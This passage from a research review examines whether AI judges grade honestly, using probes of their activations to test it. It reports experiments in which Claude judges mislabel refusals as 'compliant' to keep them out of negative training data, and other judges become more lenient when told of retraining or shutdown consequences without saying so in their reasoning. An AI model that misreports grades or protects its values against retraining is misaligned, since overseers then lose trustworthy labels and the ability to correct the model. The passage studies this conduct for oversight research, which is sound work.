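In the standard condition, the prompt also states that "non-compliant" transcripts will become negative training examples, to discourage similar behavior in future models. An accurate label would therefore help train future models against a refusal that the judge may approve of. Claude Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT". It then noted that this label would teach future models not to behave this way, and answered "compliant". Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one run as a judge, called the labeling task an attack on the training pipeline.

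Each judge labeled transcripts 90 times per condition. The table shows how often the Claude judges gave the wrong label with and without the sentence stating the consequence.

| Judge | Wrong, consequence stated | Wrong, no consequence stated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 58 |
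| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 43 |

These judges made many errors even when the prompt stated no consequence. Lynch and colleagues inspected the reasoning in those cases and found that the judges had usually interpreted the rubric too loosely, for instance by counting a refusal as compliance with some higher-level safety rule. Such errors may be sincere, so the last column is the better measure of the consequence's effect. The values there are still large.

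The researchers also reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label only 3.3% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 16.7%. The wrong label was much more common when it would protect the refusal than when it would count against it. This suggests the mislabeling was strategic, because a judge that simply misunderstood the rubric would have made the same mistake in both conditions.

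This doesn't fully settle whether the judges knew that their labels were wrong. A bias toward protecting the refusal might lead a judge to read the rubric in a way that makes "compliant" correct, and then report that label sincerely. Lynch and colleagues tried to rule out such readings by stating explicitly that a model that refuses for ethical reasons is still non-compliant. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to, so only about 18% of calls produced a correct label. For Claude Opus 4.8, 92.2% did.

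Much of the original mislabeling depended on a loophole in the rubric. It isn't clear whether the judges believed the loophole applied or used it as an excuse, because in either case they would stop mislabeling once it was removed.

In a third experiment, the researchers restored the looser rubric and added an official "decline to label" option. The Claude judges mostly chose it, and none gave the correct label. Several still gave the wrong one, at rates from 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reversing the consequence cut these rates to at most 3.3%. Lynch and colleagues consider these the clearest failures, because the judge was allowed to decline and could easily have done so. The failures are good evidence that the judge had a motive, but weaker evidence that it knew its label was wrong. In the Claude Opus 4.8 trace that Lynch and colleagues quote, the judge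 wrote that it was "genuinely uncertain" which answer was honest. Claude Mythos Preview's remark about the literal answer is closer to an admission.

The effect also appeared in a longer task. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model tests a target model over many turns, and asked the auditor to finish with a report and a label. In 10 runs each, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 10 wrong labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave seven and GPT-5.4 gave none. When the consequence was reversed, there were no wrong labels in 30 runs. In one Claude Opus 4.6 run, the report accurately described the target's refusal, but the label was still "compliant". Anyone reading the report could have caught the error, but an automated pipeline that collected only labels would have missed it.

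The mislabeling rates in these tests are not estimates of how often judges mislabel in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were deliberately searching for failures and often tailored details of their scenarios to the models they used while developing them. The transcripts also feature a Claude model defending values that Claude models tend to hold. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 mislabeled 11.1% of calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, DeepSeek V4 12.2% and Kimi K2.6 14.4%. Those models might mislabel more on transcripts that touched on something they were inclined to protect.

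### Favoritism that came mostly from hard questions

Wrong grades that serve a judge's apparent interests can also be simple mistakes. Many studies have found that models prefer their own answers to those of other models, and some researchers take this as a sign that models recognize their own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the suspicious cases are those where the judge's own answer is the worse one. The judge often could not answer these questions correctly, so it may also be unable to tell which answer is better.

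As a control, they took each question where the judge's own answer lost to a rival's and found another model's answer that also lost to that rival. They then compared how much probability the judge gave to its own losing answer and to the other model's. Only any excess for its own answer can count as favoritism toward itself.

On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own losing answers an average of 54.1% of the vote and other models' losing answers about 34%, a difference of 20 points. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own losing answers 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, controlling for the votes given to other models' losing answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The judges were also about as uncertain about other models' losing answers as about their own.

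Some self-preference remained, especially in larger Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that part of it may come from favoring a certain style, which would be bias rather than knowing misgrading.

The 89.6% figure shouldn't be applied to the other experiments, which used newer models and a different kind of pressure, but it shows how misleading a raw rate can be. Claude Mythos Preview's 85.6% is a poor measure of motivated mislabeling on its own, because the model also got 27.8% wrong when the prompt stated no consequence.

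### Relying on what the judge writes

The evidence that judges knowingly misgraded in these experiments relies heavily on their visible reasoning, which may be incomplete or unfaithful. The traces that Lynch and colleagues quote are also summaries from the companies' public services, not the raw reasoning. A summary might turn a passing doubt into a firm statement or omit the step where the judge changed its conclusion.

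A judge's verdicts can also shift without the judge mentioning why. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three judges rated 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In some conditions, the prompt added that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained or shut down. In another, it added that high scores would lead to the model being deployed to millions of users. Averaged over two safety benchmarks, each addition lowered the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 2 to 4 percentage points. The largest drop was from 33.1% to 23.3%, for DeepSeek-R1-32B on subtly harmful responses.

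Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of that judge's reasoning traces for words suggesting awareness of the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading the reasoning cannot detect this bias. The result is a little hard to believe, because their search terms include ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes come up in reasoning about harmful chemistry. Even if the search worked perfectly, finding no mention of the consequences wouldn't show that the judge was hiding anything. The judges became more lenient even when a high score would expose millions of people to the model, so the leniency looks more automatic than deliberate.

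Activations could provide evidence that the text doesn't, but these studies didn't examine them. Gupta and colleagues had access only through a commercial service, Roytburg and colleagues used vote probabilities, and the labeling experiments and the replication relied on outputs and written reasoning. Potter and colleagues based their account of what the critics were thinking on the scratchpads. Five of their eight models are closed, so outside researchers couldn't have probed them.

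The labeling experiment would suit a probe well, because the transcript stays the same while the stated consequence changes. If a judge still represents the refusal as non-compliance when it reports "compliant", a good probe should give about the same reading in both conditions. If the judge has instead come to represent the refusal as compliance, the reading should change with the label. Anthropic could run this test on its Claude models. Outside researchers could try it on open models such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, but those gave only 11 and 13 wrong labels in 90 calls, and some of these were probably ordinary errors.

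## Judges whose activations predict the right grade better than their scores do

Researchers have probed dozens of open judges on ordinary grading tasks, which, unlike the labeling and peer-grading experiments, give judges no reason to misreport. The judges' activations often predicted the right grade better than their reported scores did. An auditor needs to know how large this gap usually is in judges that nobody suspects before drawing conclusions from a gap in a suspect judge.

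### How the finding built up

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges from four model families, with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each pair of texts, they ran the judge on two prompts, one naming the first text as the better one and the other naming the second. They subtracted one activation vector from the other, which cancels most of what the prompts have in common. They trained some probes on human labels. Other probes used no labels and took the direction along which these differences varied most. Even the label-free probes agreed with people better than the judges' own answers did, except in the smallest model. This matters because a probe without labels can't have learned the annotators' standards from them.

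Other researchers found similar gaps, with some limits. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined score-token logits from many layers, not just the last, and improved agreement with human scores by up to 7.5% over the best alternative. Girrbach and colleagues found that probes helped most when a judge's output probabilities were poorly calibrated. Probability-weighted scores from Qwen3 14B picked the better response 64% of the time on average, compared with 78% for probes on the same model. For Phi-4, both methods reached about 80%, and its probes did clearly worse than its scores on benchmarks with a single rating per response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found large gaps in small models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. However, they trained and tested their probes on scores from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, so their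 results measure how well the probes imitate DeepSeek-V3. *JudgeBreak* reports that probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better text 78.1% of the time across 95 settings, compared with 70.1% for the best outside judge, but this compares different models and doesn't measure a gap within one judge.

### Fifty judges on a benchmark built to mislead them

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran by far the largest study, with 64 open-weight evaluators and 14 datasets. Fifty of the evaluators are ordinary judges from 21 model families that write a verdict. Another five are very large judges used only for checks at scale, and nine are reward models, which output a number instead of text. Many of these models are well behind the current frontier.

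The most striking result comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers to the same instruction. The adversarial pairs are chosen so that the answer that looks better on the surface, often the longer one, is worse. The 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 48.3% of the time, slightly below chance.

Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Accuracy fell to 45.6% because the preference for one position had partly masked the preference for longer answers. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs, so they were generally capable of the task.

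The researchers then trained two kinds of probe on each judge's activations, using the benchmark's human labels, and tested them on pairs left out of training. The *lens probe* uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. This gives one provisional verdict per layer. The probe learns a weight for each verdict plus an offset, so it has 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. The *residual-stream probe* compresses the activations themselves to 48 numbers and learns a weight for each.

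Averaged over the 50 judges, the lens probe was right 75.8% of the time and the residual-stream probe 84.6%. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labeled examples of misleading pairs, which the judges didn't have. But they did more than learn that the judges were usually wrong on these pairs, since reversing every verdict would have brought average accuracy only to 54.4%.

### Checking whether the probe only measures length

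On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. Activations carry information about length, so a probe could do well by detecting length rather than quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked for this in several ways.

They first measured nine surface features of the answers, including length, position and formatting such as headers, lists and bold text. They estimated how much of the probe's input these features could account for, subtracted that part and trained the probe on the remainder. The residual-stream probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, and the lens probe's from 75.8% to 61.0%. So a large part of the original advantage depended on surface features, mostly length. In a follow-up on four benchmarks, removing length alone had almost the same effect as removing all nine features.

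With shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn, the residual-stream probe scored 50.7%, about what guessing would give. The probe trained on the real labels beat its shuffled counterpart for all 50 judges, so its 68.6% accuracy is very unlikely to be an artifact of the fitting.

In a subset of pairs chosen so that length no longer indicated the right answer, the probe was right on 68.4% and the averaged verdict on 48.2%. These results are close to those from subtracting the surface features, even though the two methods work differently.

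Their last check compared the two probes. The residual-stream probe has access to everything the lens probe uses, and it did better on seven of eight benchmarks. This provides little evidence about surface features, but it suggests that the lens probe's results understate how much information the activations contain.

The 68.6% figure is only an approximate measure of the signal about quality. Better answers on adversarial LLMBar tend to be shorter, so subtracting everything related to length probably removes some real information about quality. But the subtraction covers only the features the researchers measured, and an unmeasured one, such as tone, might still contribute to the figure.

 

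### Predicting where the gap will appear

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other benchmarks of paired answers. Across all eight, the lens probe beat the reported verdict by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and it did better in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark. The average gain was positive in each of the 21 model families, so the overall gain isn't due to a few unusual models.

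However, the gain varied greatly between benchmarks. To predict it, the researchers defined a *surface-confound score*, which is the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers. A score near 0.5 means that length doesn't help predict which answer people preferred, and a score near 1 means that length predicts it almost perfectly. Calculating the score requires some labeled examples but no activations.

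| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Reported verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
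| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the surface-confound score and the lens probe's gain over the reported verdict was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both ranked the benchmarks identically. Eight is a small sample, but the correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers left out any one benchmark. Surface-confound scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracy on a benchmark predicted the gain much less well, with a correlation of 0.21.

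Part of the gain doesn't require activations. Averaging the verdict over both orders to correct for position raised mean accuracy across the eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%. The lens probe reached 69.4%, so averaging alone accounted for about 40% of the improvement. On half the benchmarks, the probe had little or no advantage over the averaged verdict. It gained only about one percentage point on Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF, and did slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

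In a smaller comparison with six judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram tested the probe against two other methods, telling the judges to ignore length and position or taking the majority of five sampled verdicts. The probe beat both methods by 17 to 21 percentage points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length was misleading, but had no advantage on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

The researchers also predicted that the gap would disappear when a judge scores one answer at a time, because there is no rival answer whose length or position could sway the judge. On two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages, the probes did no better than the reported scores. This is weak support for the prediction, because the reported scores and the probes' estimates both had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other for the reported scores). With only 80 human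 scores per set, the test may have been too noisy to find a gap. Lai and colleagues did find an advantage from using earlier layers on single-answer scoring, so scoring one answer at a time doesn't by itself eliminate it.

Probes rarely transferred well between benchmarks. On a benchmark they had not been trained on, they beat the judge's reported verdict in only one of eight cases, although pooling training data from several datasets gave a small gain of about three points. Probes that had found a general assessment of quality inside the judge should have transferred better, so they probably learned, at least in part, what distinguished good answers on a particular benchmark.

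The probe's signal can still be useful for training. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference labels for adversarial LLMBar pairs. The labels came from a judge's verdicts, a probe on the same judge, or people. On 80 test pairs, the model trained on verdicts was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for probe labels and 82.5% for human labels. On RewardBench 2, using probe labels instead of verdicts gained at most about three points.

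### Decoding a preference, changing a verdict and using the information

Suppose a judge compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one and picks the long one. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about the judge's activations. *Decodability* means that a probe can predict from the activations that people would prefer the short answer. *Causal influence* means that editing the activations changes the judge's pick. *Causal use* means that the judge relied on the information the probe reads to make its pick. Their experiments established decodability and causal influence but not causal use, and they avoid saying that the judge "knows" the right answer.

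To test whether a judge's activations causally influence its verdict, the researchers used patching on 41 of the judges. They ran a judge on a pair of answers, then ran it again with the answers swapped. They copied the residual stream from the swapped run into the original run at a single depth, at the position where the judge is about to give its verdict, and checked whether the verdict changed. They repeated this at 10 depths for 8 to 12 pairs per judge and recorded the earliest depth at which patching changed the verdict on most pairs.

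Patching first worked at a median depth of 0.58, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. The final verdict first became readable with the logit lens at a median depth of 0.91. In a judge with 40 layers, these depths correspond to about layers 23 and 36. Patching worked at an earlier depth than the logit lens in 34 of the 39 judges for which the researchers had both measurements. The middle layers apparently hold information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the lens cannot yet decode. These figures are rough because the researchers tested only 10 depths and few pairs.

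Patching copies everything at that position, including any preference based on an answer's length or order, so it shows roughly where the verdict forms but not whether information about quality contributed to it. The depth at which patching first changed a judge's verdict also had no detectable relationship with how much the probe improved on that judge's scores (rank correlation 0.06).

Other interventions showed some of what does drive verdicts. Switching off a few attention components reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that represents length. Removing it eliminated the judges' bias toward longer answers, but their verdicts agreed with people no more often than before. If length bias alone had kept a sound assessment out of the verdict, removing that bias should have made the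 judges more accurate.

Maiya and colleagues had earlier tested more directly whether the information a probe finds affects a judge's answers. They removed the direction their probe had learned from the judge's activations at every layer, so the activations could no longer carry information along it. If the judge relied on that direction, its answers should have become worse. Across five judges, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. They took this as evidence that the judges were not using what the probes had found.

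This doesn't rule out causal use. Several directions can carry much the same information, so a judge might rely on one that the probe missed. Maiya and colleagues also read activations after the prompt had named one choice as better. Their probes may therefore respond to whether the model agrees with that statement, which could involve different features from those it uses to reach a verdict.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides evidence that judges have a shared evaluation stage. The researchers traced a small network of connections in the middle and later layers that judges use across several grading tasks, and called it the "Latent Evaluator". Disabling it severely impaired the judges' grading but did much less damage to most of their factual knowledge. The network feeds separate branches that turn the evaluation into a rating or a category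 label, and the researchers attribute inconsistencies between these formats to the branches. A judge could therefore form one assessment but report it differently in each format. These results don't show that the assessment is correct when the verdict is wrong, or that a quality probe reads the same computation.

### What the activations add when judges grade summaries

Haldar and colleagues looked for the gap in judges that grade one text at a time. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 older systems wrote about 100 articles. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

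- Coherence is how well the sentences fit together.
- Consistency is whether the article supports every claim.
- Fluency is how well written the individual sentences are.
- Relevance is whether the summary selects the important content.

The researchers treated the median expert rating as the right grade. Their judges were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B.

They fitted probes to the output of a *sparse autoencoder* as well as to raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a *feature*, and researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognizable concepts more often than individual activations do. Gemma's list has 16,384 features, but only about 45 were active on a typical summary, and between 132 and 152 were ever active for a given criterion.

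Haldar and colleagues kept the features that were active unusually often on either good or bad summaries. For coherence, 48.6% of the training summaries had a rating of 4 or 5. If a feature were active on 40 summaries and only 10 of them (25%) had such a rating, its effect size would be 2(arcsin √0.25 − arcsin √0.486), or about −0.50. To be kept, a feature needed an effect size above 0.2 in magnitude and a statistically significant association with the ratings. For Gemma, 42 to 87 features per criterion passed. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings, only two to five passed on average, so chance can't account for most of the original features.

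They measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. The table compares three ways of getting a grade from each judge. The "fitted output" column comes from a model trained on the same expert ratings as the activation probe, but its only input was the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5.

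| Judge and criterion | Reported score | Fitted output | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3, consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Gemma 3, fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 3, relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 3.5, coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Qwen 3.5, consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Qwen 3.5, fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
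| Qwen 3.5, relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The activation probe agreed with the experts better than the reported score did in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemma on consistency, where the reported score did better. The two improvements on relevance were small enough to be noise.

Fluency has by far the largest gap, but most of it seems to come from how the judges used the scale. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a median of 5 for fluency. Gemma matched the experts' score only 13% of the time, and usually scored lower when it disagreed. The prompt told judges to look for formatting problems and capitalization errors, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. A judge that followed the prompt literally would mark down nearly every summary, which the experts evidently didn't do. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may have contributed to the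 failure. Crowd workers also disagreed systematically with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39, so the problem isn't unique to AI judges.

Gemma's unrounded scores still tended to rank the more fluent summaries higher, with a modest rank correlation of 0.25, so its output already contained information about fluency that mainly needed converting to the experts' scale. Fitting a model to Gemma's output probabilities raised alpha from −0.419 to 0.380, closing about 80% of the gap to the activation probe's 0.558. The remaining 0.178 is a fairer estimate of what the activations added than the full gap. For coherence, fitting Gemma's output made little difference, so the probe's advantage there is harder to explain by a difference in scale.

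It is also unclear what the features represent. Haldar and colleagues looked up automatically generated descriptions of Gemma's selected features and found that many concerned numbers or code, while a few mentioned rating scales. They had recorded the activations just before the judge gave its score, so some features may reflect producing a number more than the assessment behind it. However, the descriptions come from other kinds of text, and a feature associated with numbers there could still carry information about a summary's quality. The researchers didn't edit any features to see whether the scores changed, so their results show only that grades can be decoded from the features.

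The way they split the data leaves another possible explanation. They assigned summaries to the training and test sets at random within each rating level, so summaries by the same system could appear in both. A probe could therefore learn to recognize a weak system's style during training and give that system's test summaries low grades without assessing each one. The system's identity accounted for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, enough to help a probe considerably.

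Haldar and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. A probe that recognized only the system should do about equally well with features chosen for any of the four criteria, but features chosen for the criterion in question always worked best. A probe given 13 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached an alpha of only 0.138 on coherence and zero or below on the other criteria. But these statistics may not capture everything that distinguishes one system's writing from another's. Testing the probe on systems left out of its training data would be more convincing, but the researchers decided that grouping the data by system would leave too few summaries at some ratings.

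## Why a gap between activations and score is not yet proof of concealment

When a probe predicts the right grade better than the judge's own score does, it is tempting to conclude that the judge is holding something back. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A probe can decode the right grade from the judge's activations.
2. So the judge holds that grade as its own assessment.
3. The judge reports a different grade.
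4. So the judge misgrades knowingly.

Researchers can measure what a probe decodes and what the judge reports. If the judge really holds one grade as its assessment while reporting another, the conclusion follows fairly directly. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 2, the inference from the measured difference to what the judge holds. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't make that inference, since they leave open whether the judges used the decoded information at all.

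The measurements are also weaker evidence about a single grade than about an average. On Chatbot Arena, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 56.6% of the time, and the better probe did so 63.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, the probe would be wrong in about 43% of their disagreements.

### A probe can learn the grading task from its labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe shows what a model has represented or only what the probe has learned. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They also built a *control task*, which gives each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 part-of-speech labels, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have represented these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing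 each word's label.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the control task, which used random labels. Hewitt and Liang call this 26-point difference the probe's *selectivity*. A small neural network with one hidden layer did about as well on real parts of speech (97.3%), but it also reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is more trustworthy, though 71.2% accuracy on random labels still reflects a lot of memorization.

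The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the one where it is most selective. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A researcher who picks the layer for a quality probe by accuracy alone might choose one where the accuracy depends more on what the probe learned in training and less on what the layer encodes.

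The shuffled-label tests that researchers have run on judges don't fully address this. Shuffling the grades leaves no rule to learn, so even a capable probe will do no better than chance on new examples. A control task instead uses a rule that the probe could learn but the judge had no reason to compute. For example, a researcher could assign each answer a made-up grade that depends only on its first word, then test the probe on new answers that start with the same words.

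*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words. A probe on a judge might score low on the control task because it is bad at memorizing words, yet still be good at learning to grade from features such as length or formatting.

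The poor transfer of Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes between benchmarks suggests that quality probes do learn from their labels in this way.

### Human labels reflect what people think

A model trained on human feedback probably represents what raters are likely to say. A probe trained on human ratings could therefore act like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and read that prediction instead of the judge's own assessment. The gap would then show that the judge's score differs from its prediction of the raters' score, and the judge's score could still be sincere.

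On MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's better probe matched the human labels 75.6% of the time, while people matched one another only 64.6% of the time. A probe can exceed the human rate by learning the regularities of one fixed set of labels. The human rate shows that reasonable graders often differ on this benchmark, so a judge that departs from the labels may simply disagree with them.

### Searching for the model's own view without labels

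In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using any human labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". For a judge, the question might be "Is this function correct?" The researcher records the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average "yes" activation from the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from the "no" versions. This stops the probe from merely detecting which word comes last. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimizes this loss, averaged over all questions:

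loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The term on the left penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the other term penalizes a lack of confidence. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

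Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to push models toward wrong answers. This worked only on UnifiedQA, whose answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would hope to see this pattern in a judge that knows the right grade but reports a wrong one, although the result comes from a single model.

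Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting knowledge. For any yes/no property of the question, such as whether the code contains a comment, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe might not be able to express it, and training might not find it.

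Their experiments show that training often finds such probes. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews, contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods had learned to detect the added word, and so had many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy.

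They got a similar result with a more realistic distraction. When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the final example but showed that she always misclassified companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer in this test.

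Farquhar and colleagues conclude that label-free methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They expect stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem, because a model can also represent other people's beliefs, which are consistent too. They acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs, since a probe that checked whether two words in the prompt matched would have given the same results.

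Maiya and colleagues' label-free probes provide some of the better evidence about judges, but that evidence is weaker because the probes used essentially one of the methods that Farquhar and colleagues showed can detect the wrong feature. They could have found another prominent feature that happened to match people's preferences. If a grading prompt mentions that a senior engineer approved the code, a label-free probe might detect the engineer's opinion instead of the judge's. A conflict between the probe and the score would then mean only that the judge disagreed with the engineer.

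Going back to labels doesn't fully solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, but they point out that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

### An assessment can get lost on the way to the score

Even if the judge forms a sound assessment of its own, its score can differ from that assessment without concealment, because the judge has to convert the assessment into the required output format.

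*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes/no verdict on whether they were similar. The two answers would lead a user to different conclusions about the same pair, although they don't flatly contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of the scale.

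To find out where such differences arise, the researchers ran a model on a prompt that led it to give a rating of 5. They copied the activations of its shared evaluation components into a run that would normally have ended in "No" or another negative label. If these components carry the judgment and the output stage can use it, the label should turn positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the label turned positive in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks and in 66% on the fifth. The model always answered in the label format and never output "5".

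The other four models were much less consistent. In Gemma-3-27B, the label changed in 96.8% of cases on the sentence-comparison task but in no more than about 5% on the other tasks. The researchers think some output branches don't respond to the copied pattern, especially when three labels compete. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluation depends on the format. So the evidence that one assessment feeds several unreliable output branches is strong for Qwen2.5-7B but only partial for the other models.

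The same researchers found a single direction that changed the judge's rating when they edited it. The direction could also serve as a rating without any training on human labels, and on most combinations of model and task it agreed with the correct ratings almost as well as a fully supervised probe. This supports step 2 better than an ordinary quality probe does, because the direction affects the judge's output. For the same reason, the direction probably agrees with the reported score in most cases, so it may not reveal much about a judge whose score differs from its assessment.

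An auditor can test whether the gap comes from converting the judgment into a score by asking for the same judgment as a rating, a yes/no verdict and a comparison. A gap that appears in only one format probably comes from the conversion, because a judge deliberately protecting some piece of work would have little reason to do so only when asked for a number.

### Bias can change what the judge represents

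A biased judge may not have a sound assessment to conceal. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* using matched versions of answers with identical content. Some versions had an irrelevant cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful or a label attributing it to an outdated model.

Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Negative cues lowered every judge's scores, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Notes about unimpressed reviewers had the largest effect on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its scores by 1.56 points. Most positive cues had little effect, but a claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised scores.

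Xu and colleagues found that, in the three open models they examined, the cues shifted activations in a direction specific to each type of bias. Adding that direction while the judge read a clean answer lowered the score, much as the cue itself would have. Subtracting it while the judge read a biased version brought the score close to normal. A random direction of the same length had an effect at most a tenth as large.

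If the cue changes the judge's assessment itself, the low score is sincere, even if a probe can still find some information about the answer's real quality. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't establish it. They edited layers ranging from 7 to 31, and an edit near the output could change the score without changing the assessment. They describe the directions as sufficient to control the score, not as the only or natural way the judge arrives at it.

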